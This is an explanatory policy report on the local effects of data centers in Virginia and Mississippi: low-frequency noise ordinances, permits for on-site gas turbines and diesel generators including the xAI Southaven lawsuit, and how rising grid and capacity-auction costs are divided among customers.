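Bray and Dominici found no study that compared residents' health with their exposure to data center noise, so any claim about its health effects has to rely on studies of other kinds of noise.

Strong evidence from studies of road, rail and aircraft noise shows that annoyance and disturbed sleep increase with exposure, and also links exposure to heart disease. The WHO recommends a yearly average below 40 dB(A) outdoors at night, according to Buxton; its later guideline for road traffic is 45. These guidelines may be too strict for a data center's steady hum, because traffic noise comes in bursts that wake people, but they may be too lenient if the hum is low-pitched and passes through walls.

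A systematic review of observational studies on low-frequency noise in general found consistent links with annoyance and weaker evidence of a link with poor sleep. Laboratory and field studies suggest that low or tonal sound can annoy people and disturb their sleep even at levels within dB(A) guidelines. About 2.5 percent of people are thought to be unusually sensitive to low-frequency noise.

People are less annoyed by the same noise when they see some benefit from its source and think officials treated them fairly. A lower tax rate might make the hum easier for some Loudoun residents to accept, while a by-right approval that gave them no hearing might make it harder. A future health study would have to separate the effects of noise from those of these attitudes, diesel exhaust, traffic and housing quality, and account for the possibility that people who can afford to move have already left.

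### Ordinances and fines

From 1989 until early 2023, Prince William's noise ordinance exempted commercial heating and cooling equipment from its 55 dB night limit in residential areas. Bristow Beat's *County Updates Noise Ordinance as 'First Step' to Quiet Data Centers* gave the penalties after the change as $250 and then $500, but the official who supplied those figures later corrected them to a misdemeanor with a fine of up to $1,000.

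Prince William County changed its rules on steady noise again, effective 1 May 2026. Under the county's *Steady Tonal Noise*, violators face rising civil fines and then misdemeanor charges, the more serious of which carries a maximum fine of $500 in Virginia. If the county collected $500 every night, the company would pay $182,500 a year. At that rate, the fines would take more than 160 years to match what residents think Amazon's new fans cost. Fines this small can embarrass a company, but they give it no financial reason to replace its cooling system.

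The county does not accept anonymous complaints. It aims to test within 48 to 72 hours, and by then a change in the weather or the load on the servers may have altered the noise.

Most Virginia rules are weaker. Turner read 73 of them in 43 localities and found that 40 set no numeric limit and only eight mention tonal sound. Many depend on whether a noise is "plainly audible" inside a neighbor's home, a test that is easier to apply to a car stereo than to a hum. EESI, an environmental policy nonprofit, makes the same point about ordinances nationally, and adds that the Environmental Protection Agency still has the power to run noise investigations, as it did in the 1970s. Loudoun considered regulating tonal noise in 2016, when staff put the cost at $1,000 for software and training. The county decided against it after staff warned that such a rule "may place the County at a competitive disadvantage"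 in attracting data centers.

Neighbors can also sue for nuisance even if the noise is within decibel limits. Residents of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, have done so over a hard-to-measure hum from a Microsoft data center, according to *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances* (Freedman, 2026).

### Limits by pitch

A noise rule can set a separate limit for each band of pitch, so that a loud low tone breaks the rule even when the total sound level is modest. Nelson Acoustics proposed nine such limits for nights in Prince William and nine for days. The night limits run from 60 dB at 31.5 Hz down to 30 dB at 8,000 Hz. A site exactly at all nine night limits would measure 43 dB(A) in total, 12 below the old limit. The memo forecasts that 10 percent of suburban residents would still be highly annoyed in the long run, compared with 25 percent under the old rule.

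Turner reports that county staff raised all 18 values by 6 dB and that the board made them advisory. The legal test is now a limit in dB(C). The sponsor, Supervisor Kenny Boddye, defends the change in *Noise Ordinance Revisions Offer Balance and Accountability*, arguing that testing by band is expensive and invites lawsuits, and that the proposed limits were the strictest in the nation and would have hurt places such as an ice rink.

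The memo's comparison with four other codes partly supports Boddye. At low frequencies, the proposed night limits were stricter than those of Oregon, Illinois, New Jersey and the Virginia town of Warrenton, although Illinois was as strict or stricter from 500 Hz up. With the extra 6 dB, the proposed limits came within 2 dB of Oregon's in every band. Oregon has put similar limits in law, which weakens the claim that they are unworkable, but its code doesn't show how often anyone enforces them.

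A dB(C) limit can also be set below the noise a neighborhood already has. One resident asked the county for a night limit of 45 dB(C), according to meeting notes published by Prince William County (2025). The median night levels that Nelson Acoustics recorded in neighborhoods without data centers add up to about 52 dB(C), so many quiet streets would exceed that limit even without a data center. The proposed night limits add up to about 60 dB(C). Residents' figures for Great Oak after the retrofit, which include traffic noise, are 60 to 63 dB(C).

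Background noise also limits enforcement. To charge a data center with a violation, an inspector has to subtract the other sounds:

site's sound = 10 × log₁₀(10^(total ÷ 10) − 10^)

If the total is 58 dB and the background is 52 dB, the data center contributes about 57 dB. If the total is only 54 dB, the gap is less than 3 dB, which is too small for a reliable calculation, so the county treats the case as unenforceable. A data center can therefore be nearly as loud as the traffic around it without risking a fine, even when neighbors can clearly hear it.

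Loudoun County's draft zoning changes would add noise policies for data centers and substations, and officials acknowledge that the current rules handle some low-frequency sounds poorly, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun County Reviews Zoning Updates for Data Center Noise Management* (2026).

### Sound studies, setbacks and quieter cooling

A county can ask for a sound study before it approves a site, as Fairfax did in Chantilly. In 2025 a Prince William official told residents that the county had no legal authority to require one. The state's 2026 law on site assessments now requires one, but only out to 500 feet, so it might have missed Yanes's house.

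Microsoft's *Noise fact sheet* describes a noise model for every site, along with walls, buffers and mufflers. Such models are useful, but Bray and Dominici put their realistic error at 5 to 8 dB at nearby homes, so a home with a forecast of 50 dB(A) could get 57. The forecasts also depend on the operator following the plan, for instance by running fans more slowly on hot nights.

Turner found that no Virginia locality requires developers to measure the existing sound before they build. Measuring this baseline costs a few thousand dollars. Without one, Nelson had to use Bonneville Lane as a stand-in for what Great Oak might have sounded like before Amazon came.

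Distance reduces noise reliably but takes a lot of land. A house 600 feet from a data center would have to be about 1,900 feet away to get the 10 dB reduction that Amazon's retrofit achieved.

Walls block a low hum much less effectively than a high-pitched whine. The consultancy that identified the North Dakota tone, which sells noise control itself, says that $5 million spent on quieting the Atlas Power site was wasted. Changing the equipment usually works better. Silencers on the Chantilly air handlers were expected to cut their sound from 85 to 71 dB(A). Bray and Dominici estimate that the noisiest air-cooled equipment emits 15 to 30 dB more than designs that cool the servers with liquid and need far fewer fans. Their estimate covers only equipment, and nobody has compared whole sites. Liquid-cooled buildings still need some outdoor fans to remove heat.

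Quieter equipment costs least when it is chosen before construction. Nelson Acoustics warns that residents who have already lived with too much noise may need a larger reduction to be satisfied. New fans would do little for neighbors in Sterling or Southaven, where turbines run day and night and sound more like a power plant.

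## What air permits and emissions studies show about on-site gas power

The turbines in Sterling and Southaven run because the data centers were ready for power before the grid could supply it. A data center takes 12 to 18 months to build, but connecting a new one to the grid in Northern Virginia can take up to seven years, according to Cleanview's *Vantage VA2*, a profile of the Sterling campus. A developer that burns gas on site can open years earlier, which also brings the county tax revenue sooner. A typical 250,000-square-foot building generates about $7.2 million a year in tax for Loudoun, so opening it seven years sooner brings in about $50 million more.

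Companies can also bring in turbines quickly. An xAI subsidiary bought the Southaven site in July 2025 and had three turbines there on 1 August, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, filed to begin its lawsuit over the plant's air pollution. By early January there were 27.

### Turbines, pollutants and controls

The turbines at the two sites are small for a power plant, at 13 to 25 MW each, so a large data center needs many. Sterling has eight Solar SMT-130s. In April 2026 Southaven had 14 SMT-130s and 13 larger units, mostly TM2500s. The Sterling turbines are simple-cycle, meaning their hot exhaust goes up the stack instead of making steam for a second generator. They burn more gas for each unit of electricity than a modern utility plant does.

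Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, fine particles (PM2.5), formaldehyde and carbon monoxide. Nitrogen oxides form when nitrogen and oxygen in the air react in the flame. They irritate the airways and help to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Fine particles reach deep into the lungs, and researchers have linked them to heart attacks and early death. Formaldehyde, which comes from incomplete burning, causes cancer.

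Operators can cut nitrogen oxide emissions by cooling the flame, either with special burners or by injecting water. Selective catalytic reduction can cut them much further, using ammonia and a catalyst in the exhaust duct to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. A different catalyst removes carbon monoxide and formaldehyde. None of this equipment is designed to catch fine particles.

All eight turbines in Sterling have low-emission burners and catalysts. The NAACP alleges that in Southaven only the 14 smaller turbines have catalytic reduction and the 13 larger ones rely on water injection.

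### A year of nitrogen oxides

A plant's yearly emissions are

tons = megawatts × hours × pounds per megawatt-hour ÷ 2,000

Regulators usually limit the concentration of turbine emissions in the exhaust, measured in parts per million (ppm). For a simple-cycle turbine that burns about 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour, each ppm equals roughly 0.037 pounds per megawatt-hour. The table applies that rate to a 132-megawatt plant, the size of Vantage's, running all 8,760 hours of the year. The four concentrations are federal limits listed in the Environmental Protection Agency's fact sheet *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026).

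| Concentration | Where the federal limit applies | Pounds per megawatt-hour | Tons a year from 132 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ppm | Some small older turbines, after a rebuild | 3.7 | 2,100 |
| 25 ppm | Temporary turbines | 0.92 | 530 |
| 15 ppm | New medium-sized turbines that run heavily | 0.55 | 320 |
| 5 ppm | New large turbines that run heavily, with a catalyst | 0.18 | 105 |

Adding a catalyst to a plant that already has good burners therefore cuts its nitrogen oxides by two-thirds or more.

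The NAACP estimates that 27 turbines in Southaven, with a combined capacity of 495 MW, could emit about 1,700 tons a year. By the same formula, that is 0.78 pounds per megawatt-hour, or about 21 ppm. That rate is plausible for a plant with catalysts on little more than a third of its capacity, but the total assumes that every turbine runs at full power all year. Plants keep some turbines in reserve. Vantage, for example, has 132 MW of turbines for 96 MW of computing equipment. If those turbines averaged 100 MW, they would emit about 80 tons a year at 5 ppm, instead of 105 tons at full power.

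### How an air permit works

The Clean Air Act requires a developer to get a permit before building a major source of pollution. Regulators classify a site by its potential to emit, meaning the pollution it would release in a year at full capacity unless an enforceable limit holds it lower. In places that meet federal air standards, the threshold for a plant like Southaven's is 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant. A separate program covers places where the air already fails a standard. For a single hazardous pollutant such as formaldehyde, the threshold is 10 tons a year.

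The developer of a major source must model the plant's effect on local air and show that it will not push pollution past federal standards. Regulators choose the best available controls case by case and set emission limits based on them, and the public can comment before the permit is issued. Smaller sources usually need only a minor permit from the state. S&P Global reports that major permits bring extensive and sometimes costly reviews, and that data centers often rely on minor ones.

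According to the table, a 132 MW plant at 15 ppm would be a major source under the 250-ton rule, but adding catalysts would bring it below the threshold. Developers therefore have a reason to install catalysts even where no rule requires them. The threshold can also disadvantage neighbors, because a plant that stays just under it avoids the modeling that would estimate its effect on their air.

Cars, trucks and construction machines are mobile sources, which need no air permit because the government regulates their engines at the factory. Some developers argue that turbines on trailers, which are now common, are mobile too. Others argue that a turbine is temporary if it will leave within a year or two. Federal standards define a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even when it sits on a vehicle. The dispute in Southaven is over whether a state can treat such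 a turbine differently.

### Vantage in Sterling

Vantage bought the 18-acre Sterling site in October 2021 for $46 million and applied to Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality for an air permit in May 2022. The department issued the permit, which covers the eight turbines and 51 diesel generators, on 15 September 2023. Construction had begun that April and ended in September 2025. The site was the first data center in Virginia to run entirely off the grid.

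Vantage had expected grid power. Vantage executive Jeff Tench told a U.S. Senate committee that a utility planned to allocate 100 MW to a Virginia project but withdrew the offer after construction began, according to Citizen Portal's AI-written summary of the hearing, *Vantage Data Centers says interconnection delays forced on-site gas plant in Virginia*. The description fits the Sterling project. All Virginia News reports that Dominion then told Vantage to expect power in 2040, so turbines that the company describes as a stopgap would have run around the clock for about 15 years. Residents complained for months about the exhaust and noise.

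Loudoun had little power to stop the turbines. The state had granted the air permit, and no noise complaint had led to a violation. But Dominion needed the county's approval for the Golden Substation in Sterling, which will connect to the disputed Golden-to-Mars high-voltage line. The Planning Commission recommended approval in July 2026. On 1 September the board voted 5 to 4 to delay its decision until December because Supervisor Koran Saines of the Sterling District wanted a better design. By 20 October Dominion and Vantage had reached an understanding about power for the campus, and the board moved the vote forward.

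Dominion agreed to supply the campus in about two years, some 12 years ahead of schedule. Vantage would then dismantle the turbines. The board voted 6 to 3 on 5 November to approve the substation. Chair Phyllis Randall and Supervisors Juli Briskman and Laura TeKrony voted against it. Saines said the plan would "help relieve the unbearable situation at Vantage by 12 years." Twelve days later the board adopted its pause, which covers new substations.

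The wait shrank from 14 years to two within a few weeks, which suggests that the 2040 date had a good deal to do with Vantage's place in the queue, as well as with how long equipment takes to build. The change also shows that a county's zoning vote on a substation can get results that its noise rules and the state's air permit did not. Opponents objected that nobody had adequately documented the promised benefits and that approving the substation could weaken the county's own legal challenge to the line. The first objection matters most for Sterling's residents, because the board gave up its main leverage on 5 November and the turbines will stay until about the end of 2028.

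Even then, some of the pollution will only move elsewhere, because grid power also comes partly from burning gas, at plants farther from these homes.

### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI went ahead without the permit that had taken Vantage 16 months. On 25 July 2025 one of its executives wrote to Mississippi's environmental regulator about using turbines in Southaven. Four days later the regulator replied that they would need no permit. It reasoned that they were mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay less than 12 months, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

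xAI had an earlier such plant at Colossus 1, its first data center in the area, which is in Memphis, fewer than ten miles from the Southaven plant. The NAACP alleges that a subsidiary ran turbines there without permits too. The Southaven plant, which supplies Colossus 2, is half a mile from the nearest homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups that represent the NAACP.

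The number of turbines in Southaven kept growing after the exemption and after the lawsuit.

| Date | Turbines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 3 | Consultant's emails to the regulator |
| 31 October 2025 | 18 | Aerial photographs |
| 3 January 2026 | 27 | Aerial photographs |
| June 2026 | 57 | Court filings |
| Mid-July 2026 | 59 | Regulator's emails |
| End of July 2026 | 69 | Agreement between the company and the regulator |

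The June count comes from Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), the mid-July count from Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026), and the last from Nguyen's *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (2026). SpaceX now owns xAI and calls it SpaceXAI. The counts may not all cover the same kinds of units. Some of the company's machines in Mississippi have permits, including eight converted jet engines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*.

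The NAACP sued in April 2026 under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private groups enforce it. It wants the court to shut the turbines down until xAI has permits, order the best available controls and impose fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The fines for one violation every day for a year would total at most about $45 million, or about 0.2 percent of the Southaven data center's $20 billion cost. An order to stop the turbines would hurt the company far more, and the NAACP later asked for one on an emergency basis.

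The Justice Department, Mississippi's governor and the Defense Department's chief AI officer all asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit against xAI. In October, xAI supported the government's request to pause the case and told a federal appeals court that the military "relies on Grok", xAI's chatbot, "for targeting operations", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

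Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI but could not end it by itself (The Dispute Index, 2026, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*). The Justice Department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department has that power (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

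On 30 October Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She accepted that the state regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its view, but held that the view did not bind the court. Mississippi's air plan adopts federal rules, and under those rules the plant is not a mobile source. The NAACP says the state plan has no exemption for temporary units. Brown also upheld the right of private groups to bring such suits. The ruling does not decide whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). But xAI can now hardly argue that the turbines were mobile, and its best remaining defense may be that it relied on the regulator's letter.

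The company's July agreement with the regulator requires it to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027. It had shut off 11 by 31 August, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026). The first turbines had arrived 13 months earlier, so they had passed the regulator's 12-month limit. By 1 December Colossus 2 was drawing nearly 1,000 MW from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies Memphis, according to Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026).

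That makes a shutdown order less important for Colossus 2. But Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, has announced two more data centers in Southaven and that more permits are in preparation. The case will therefore help decide whether the company can power the next buildings the same way.

### Permit limits, monitor readings and health models

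The NAACP's estimates for the first 27 turbines include 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, nearly twice the major-source threshold for formaldehyde. Newer allegations include over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. At the earlier rate of 0.78 pounds per megawatt-hour, emitting 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides would require about 1,450 MW of turbines running all year, far more power than Colossus 2 now draws from the grid. Unless the newer turbines emit much more per megawatt-hour, actual emissions have probably been lower than alleged.

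These are all potential emissions. They determine whether a plant needs a permit, but they don't show what came out of the stacks. A thermal photograph from 31 October 2025 showed at least nine of Southaven's 18 turbines running, so the plant was in use without a permit, but the photograph didn't show how much it emitted.

Air monitors in Memphis and in DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, have recorded ozone above the federal standard for several years, the NAACP reports. The number of high-ozone days in the county has risen since 2019, six years before the turbines arrived, so the turbines cannot have caused the trend. Ozone forms over hours as pollution from traffic, industry and power plants drifts and mixes, and a monitor records the total. Measuring the plant's share would require running monitors upwind and downwind of it at the same time, or testing its exhaust. The readings show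 that the area has little room for more nitrogen oxides, even though it is still officially classified as meeting the standard.

The Piedmont Environmental Council commissioned a health model of Vantage's Loudoun campus from EmPower Analytics Group, a firm with Harvard ties. The firm estimated that fine particles from the campus's turbines and diesel generators would cause $53 million to $99 million a year in health damage if the campus emitted as much as its permit allows.

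In this kind of model, analysts estimate how the wind spreads the particles, count the people exposed, apply the increase in deaths and illness that earlier studies found for each unit of exposure, and assign a dollar value to the result. Most of the total comes from early deaths. Federal agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million, so the estimate is equivalent to about four to eight deaths a year, spread thinly over a large population, and nobody could identify the individuals.

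Vantage replied that it runs well below its permitted limits. This is probably true, since the permit covers 51 diesel generators that seldom run. The damage in such models is almost proportional to emissions, so if the campus emitted a tenth of what its permit allows, the estimate would drop to $5 million to $10 million a year. That is about as much as Loudoun collects in tax from a typical data center building, but much of the health damage would fall on people downwind in other counties, which don't receive that tax. Publishing the campus's measured emissions would settle most of this dispute.

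| Evidence | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Permit limit or potential emissions | How much a site may or could emit, and whether it needs a major permit | What it did emit |
| Thermal photograph | Which turbines were running at that moment | How much they emitted |
| Exhaust test | What a turbine emitted during the test | What reached a neighbor's lungs |
| Air monitor | How polluted the air was at one place | Which source was responsible |
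| Health model | The likely scale of harm from a given level of emissions | That any particular person fell ill |

Exhaust tests would be the most useful evidence at both sites. But the January 2026 federal standards require the least testing for temporary turbines, whose emissions people dispute the most. Owners need not test these turbines every year and can rely on the manufacturer's certificate and one test in the past five years.

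### Diesel backup generators

Nearly every data center has diesel generators, and diesel is much dirtier than gas. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid give a rate for engines without emission controls that works out at about 34 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, or 180 times the rate of a gas turbine at 5 ppm. Newer engines emit less, but at the rate for engines without controls, Vantage's 40 newest generators, which total 110 MW, would emit as much in about 57 hours at full load as a turbine plant of Vantage's size would in a year at 5 ppm.

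The generators rarely run, and JLARC estimated in 2024 that they produced under 4 percent of nitrogen oxide emissions in Northern Virginia.

Data centers in Northern Virginia have 10,500 diesel generators with a capacity of nearly 27,000 MW, according to Sierra Club's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption "Deal" for Data Centers* (2026). The environmental group says Amazon alone holds minor permits for 4,200 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about as much as a mid-sized coal plant emits. The permitted totals differ greatly from JLARC's estimates, but both can be right because permits have to allow for a long emergency, while JLARC estimated emissions in ordinary use.

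Annual averages also don't show how high emissions could be on the worst day. If a grid emergency forced diesel generators to carry 5,000 MW of data center load, they would emit about 85 tons of nitrogen oxides an hour at the uncontrolled rate, or 2,000 tons in a day. That is more than the NAACP's yearly estimate for the first 27 turbines in Southaven. Newer engines might emit half as much. Nothing on this scale has happened in Northern Virginia, but it becomes more likely if utilities start asking data centers to switch to their own generators when power is short.

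### Rule changes in 2026

In January, EPA finalized new standards for turbines whose construction began after 13 December 2024. The standards require a catalyst only for large turbines that run more than 45 percent of the time. A turbine counts as large if it burns more than 850 million Btu of fuel an hour, which is about 85 MW for a simple-cycle machine. A utility that runs one 400 MW turbine steadily must meet a limit of 5 ppm. A data center that gets 400 MW from twenty small turbines has a limit of 15 ppm, or 25 ppm if the turbines are temporary. At 25 ppm, it may emit about five times as much per unit of fuel as the utility.

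Under EPA's rule, a temporary turbine can stay at a site for up to 24 months, and replacing it with another doesn't extend the limit. If it stays longer, EPA treats it as never having been temporary, so the owner is in violation for the whole period. Temporary turbines face a looser emission standard and less paperwork, but temporary status does not by itself remove the need for a major permit. EPA expects the rule as a whole to cut national emissions of nitrogen oxides by at most 296 tons a year by 2032, about a sixth of the NAACP's estimate of emissions from the first 27 turbines in Southaven.

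Reclassifying turbines as mobile sources would change far more, because a developer could then install a plant the size of Southaven's without a major permit, and the manufacturer's certificate would replace a study of the local air. The January rule exempts portable turbines that qualify as "nonroad engines", a class of mobile source, but only once EPA writes emission standards and a certification system for them. It had not done so by late May, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *EPA's New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026). Collins and Boudreau report in *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* (2026) that EPA's air chief confirmed in March that the agency was considering mobile status for large generators at data centers, including diesel ones.

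EPA has also proposed two changes to the permit process. The first, proposed in May, would let developers build the non-emitting parts of a site before they have an air permit (Guillén, 2026, *EPA plan would let work start on data centers, power plants*). Developers would save months, but a regulator may find it harder to refuse a permit for a plant whose data center is half built. The second, proposed in July, would change minor permits, the kind that most backup generators have. Sierra Club argues that this would weaken one of the few tools residents have to learn about new pollution sources and challenge them. Industry supporters reply that EPA never set clear rules for public participation and that practice already varies by state.

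Virginia's 2026 cap on emissions from data center generators is stricter than anything EPA has proposed. Mississippi's exemption for mobile generators that run for less than a year no longer protects a developer from a federal lawsuit, at least in Judge Brown's court.

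## What rate cases and grid studies show about who pays for power

Most data centers, unlike Vantage's campus in Sterling, buy their power through a utility, which has to build lines and secure power plants for them. Regulators then decide how much of the cost each group of customers pays.

### How a household bill is built

The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) in Dominion's latest rate case puts the typical household bill in July 2025 at $149.92 for 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. The bill's three main parts are a generation charge for power plants and power bought from other companies, a transmission charge for high-voltage lines, and a distribution charge for the substations and street-level lines that bring power to homes. Generation and transmission together cost a typical Dominion household $90 a month in 2023, according to JLARC.

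The SCC sets the total that Dominion may collect, then divides it among classes of similar customers. The usual principle is cost of service: each class should pay roughly what it costs to serve. Through 2026, most data centers are in the GS-4 class, along with factories and other large users.

Distribution costs are the easiest to divide among customers because a large data center usually connects to the high-voltage grid through its own substation and uses none of the street-level network. Dominion's contracts require minimum payments that recover the cost of that substation, and Virginia's electric cooperatives make the data center pay for it directly.

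Power plants and high-voltage lines serve all customers at once, so analysts have to choose how to measure each customer class's use of them. Suppose households average 500 MW over a year, reach 1,000 MW on the coldest evening, and average 850 MW across the twelve monthly peaks. Data centers use a steady 500 MW, and the two groups share $300 million of costs.

| Measure of use | Households' share | Data centers' share | Data centers pay |
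|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used over the year | 50% | 50% | $150 million |
| Average of the twelve monthly peaks | 63% | 37% | $111 million |
| Average and excess | 67% | 33% | $100 million |

The average-and-excess method divides part of the cost by average use and the rest by how far each group's peak rises above its average. Data centers with flat demand have no excess, so in this example they pay least under that method. Dominion uses average and excess for its plant costs and the twelve monthly peaks for its transmission rates. All three methods are defensible, and an analyst using any of them could report that data centers pay their cost of service.

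### Why data centers can pay their share and still raise bills

JLARC hired the consultancy Energy + Environmental Economics (E3) to calculate the class shares independently. E3 assigned households 40 percent of generation costs, compared with 41 percent in Dominion's rates, and assigned GS-4 26 percent, the same as Dominion. For transmission, E3 assigned households 53 percent instead of Dominion's 55, and GS-4 18 percent instead of 16. JLARC considered the differences small and concluded that data centers were paying their full cost of service. Compared with E3's transmission shares, Dominion's slightly favored large customers.

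The same study estimated that data center growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, in 2024 dollars. This is consistent with E3's finding, which was about how Dominion divides its current costs. The 2040 estimate also reflects how large those costs will become, so households' bills can rise even if they pay only a fair share of the total.

Suppose a utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year at a total cost of $1 billion and charges every customer the average cost, which is $100 per MWh. A household that uses one MWh a month pays $100 a month. A data center then opens and uses 2.5 million MWh a year, a steady 285 MW.

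| | Before the data center | The utility must build new plants and lines | The utility has spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of serving the data center | None | $375 million ($150 per MWh) | $150 million ($60 per MWh) |
| Total cost | $1,000 million | $1,375 million | $1,150 million |
| Household's monthly bill | $100 | $110 | $92 |
| Data center pays | Nothing | $275 million | $230 million |
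| Other customers together pay | $1,000 million | $1,100 million | $920 million |

When the utility has to build, the data center pays the same price per MWh as everyone else, but it adds $375 million in costs and pays only $275 million. Other customers cover the remaining $100 million. When the utility has spare capacity, the data center pays $80 million more than it adds, and that money helps to cover plants and lines the utility would have had to pay for anyway. In symbols,

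new average cost = (C + c × q) ÷ (Q + q)

where C and Q are the old total cost and sales, q is the new customer's use, and c is the extra cost of serving each MWh of it. The average rises whenever c is greater than C ÷ Q.

JLARC expects Virginia to be in the first situation. Even if only half the forecast demand arrives, the state would need 80 to 90 percent more generating capacity and 36 percent more transmission capacity by 2040. Power would also become scarcer, and its market price would rise for everyone. The timing of rate reviews adds a smaller problem. If Dominion sets households' share of a cost at 55 percent and data center growth then lowers the correct share to 52 percent, households overpay until the next review.

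### The forecast behind the $14 to $37

Electricity demand in Virginia was flat from 2006 to 2020 because more efficient equipment offset population growth. The University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center then forecast for JLARC that demand would double within ten years, mostly because of data centers. This forecast of unconstrained demand assumes that utilities could build everything needed in time. JLARC thinks building that much would be very difficult, so it also estimated bills if demand grew half as much.

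| Growth in demand | Added to monthly bill by 2030 | Added to monthly bill by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of unconstrained | $6 to $7 | $14 |
| Unconstrained | $22 to $23 | $33 to $37 |

The range in each row depends on whether the state meets its clean-energy law. Households paid $90 for generation and transmission in 2023, and that amount would rise 16 to 41 percent by 2040.

The forecasters used past electricity sales rather than developers' requests for power, so speculative projects did not inflate the result. The forecast closely matched PJM's own. But past sales contain little information about how fast AI will grow, and the forecast could be too high or too low.

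The bill estimates are probably too low because they leave out most new power lines within Dominion's own zone, which E3 could not predict. E3 also assumed that regulators would keep using the 2024 methods for dividing costs. If the SCC makes data centers pay more, households will pay less than JLARC estimated.

### What PJM's capacity auctions have cost

Market prices rose before the new plants came online. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners promise to have their plants available in a future year, and pays every winning seller in an area the same price per megawatt of capacity. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) lists the results.

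| Year beginning in June | Price per MW per day | Price × capacity bought |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $34.13 | $2.2 billion |
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

If a household's supplier bought all its capacity in the auction, a household that needs 3 kilowatts would have paid about $2.60 a month at the 2024 price and would pay about $30 at the 2028 price. Many suppliers do not buy everything there, and PJM warns that its $16.4 billion total is not what customers will pay, because utilities that own plants or have long-term contracts avoid some of the auction price. Dominion owns many plants, so its customers are less exposed to auction prices than those of a utility that buys all its power.

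PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.3 billion of the latest capacity auction's cost, or 38 percent, to data centers, according to Utility Dive. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total to them, or 46 percent. These amounts include data centers that do not exist yet, because PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts. In the December 2025 auction, data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of the 5,250 MW rise in forecast peak demand, according to PJM (2025).

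The rest of the increase has other causes. For the 2025 delivery year, PJM changed how it measures a plant's reliable output, and it says this is partly why sellers have offered less capacity since. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* also attributes slow construction to global supply chains. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by New Jersey's utility regulator, adds that investors hesitate to build because they don't know how many data centers will come or how PJM will change its rules.

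A price cap has kept the totals down. PJM estimates that the latest auction would have cost $13.3 billion more without the cap, or $29.7 billion, although sellers might have made different offers. Based on the market monitor's figures, the same auction would have cost about $10.1 billion without data centers, at a price well below the cap. Data centers would account for about two-thirds of the uncapped cost, compared with 38 percent of the capped cost.

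The latest auction drew only about 525 MW of new capacity, even though high prices are supposed to attract new power plants. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centers. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep that pledge under PJM's current rules, because data centers and households buy in the same auction. He wants data centers to contract for their own plants or buy capacity in a separate auction.

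### What past prices show

Statistical studies of past prices support both sides of the argument. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported in 2025 that states where electricity use grew faster from 2019 to 2024 tended to have smaller price increases, which is consistent with the spare-capacity example. But the period ended before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025, so the result is weak evidence about a grid that is short of power plants.

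Newer county studies suggest the opposite. Ma, citing Alvarez and colleagues and two other papers from 2026, reports that electricity prices rise where data centers open. It is hard to attribute the whole increase to data centers, because a household's price usually depends on its utility's whole territory rather than its county.

Ma's own study covers power plants, not prices. Across U.S. counties from 2010 to 2024, a 2.7-fold increase in data center floor area was associated with about 3 MW of additional new generating capacity, or 2 MW after Ma limited the influence of extreme cases such as Loudoun. The association was negative in the Northeast. A single large data center can need 100 MW, so even if the estimates are right, local construction has supplied only a small part of the power, and the rest has to come over the grid from elsewhere.

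### Newer evidence on whether data centers pay their share

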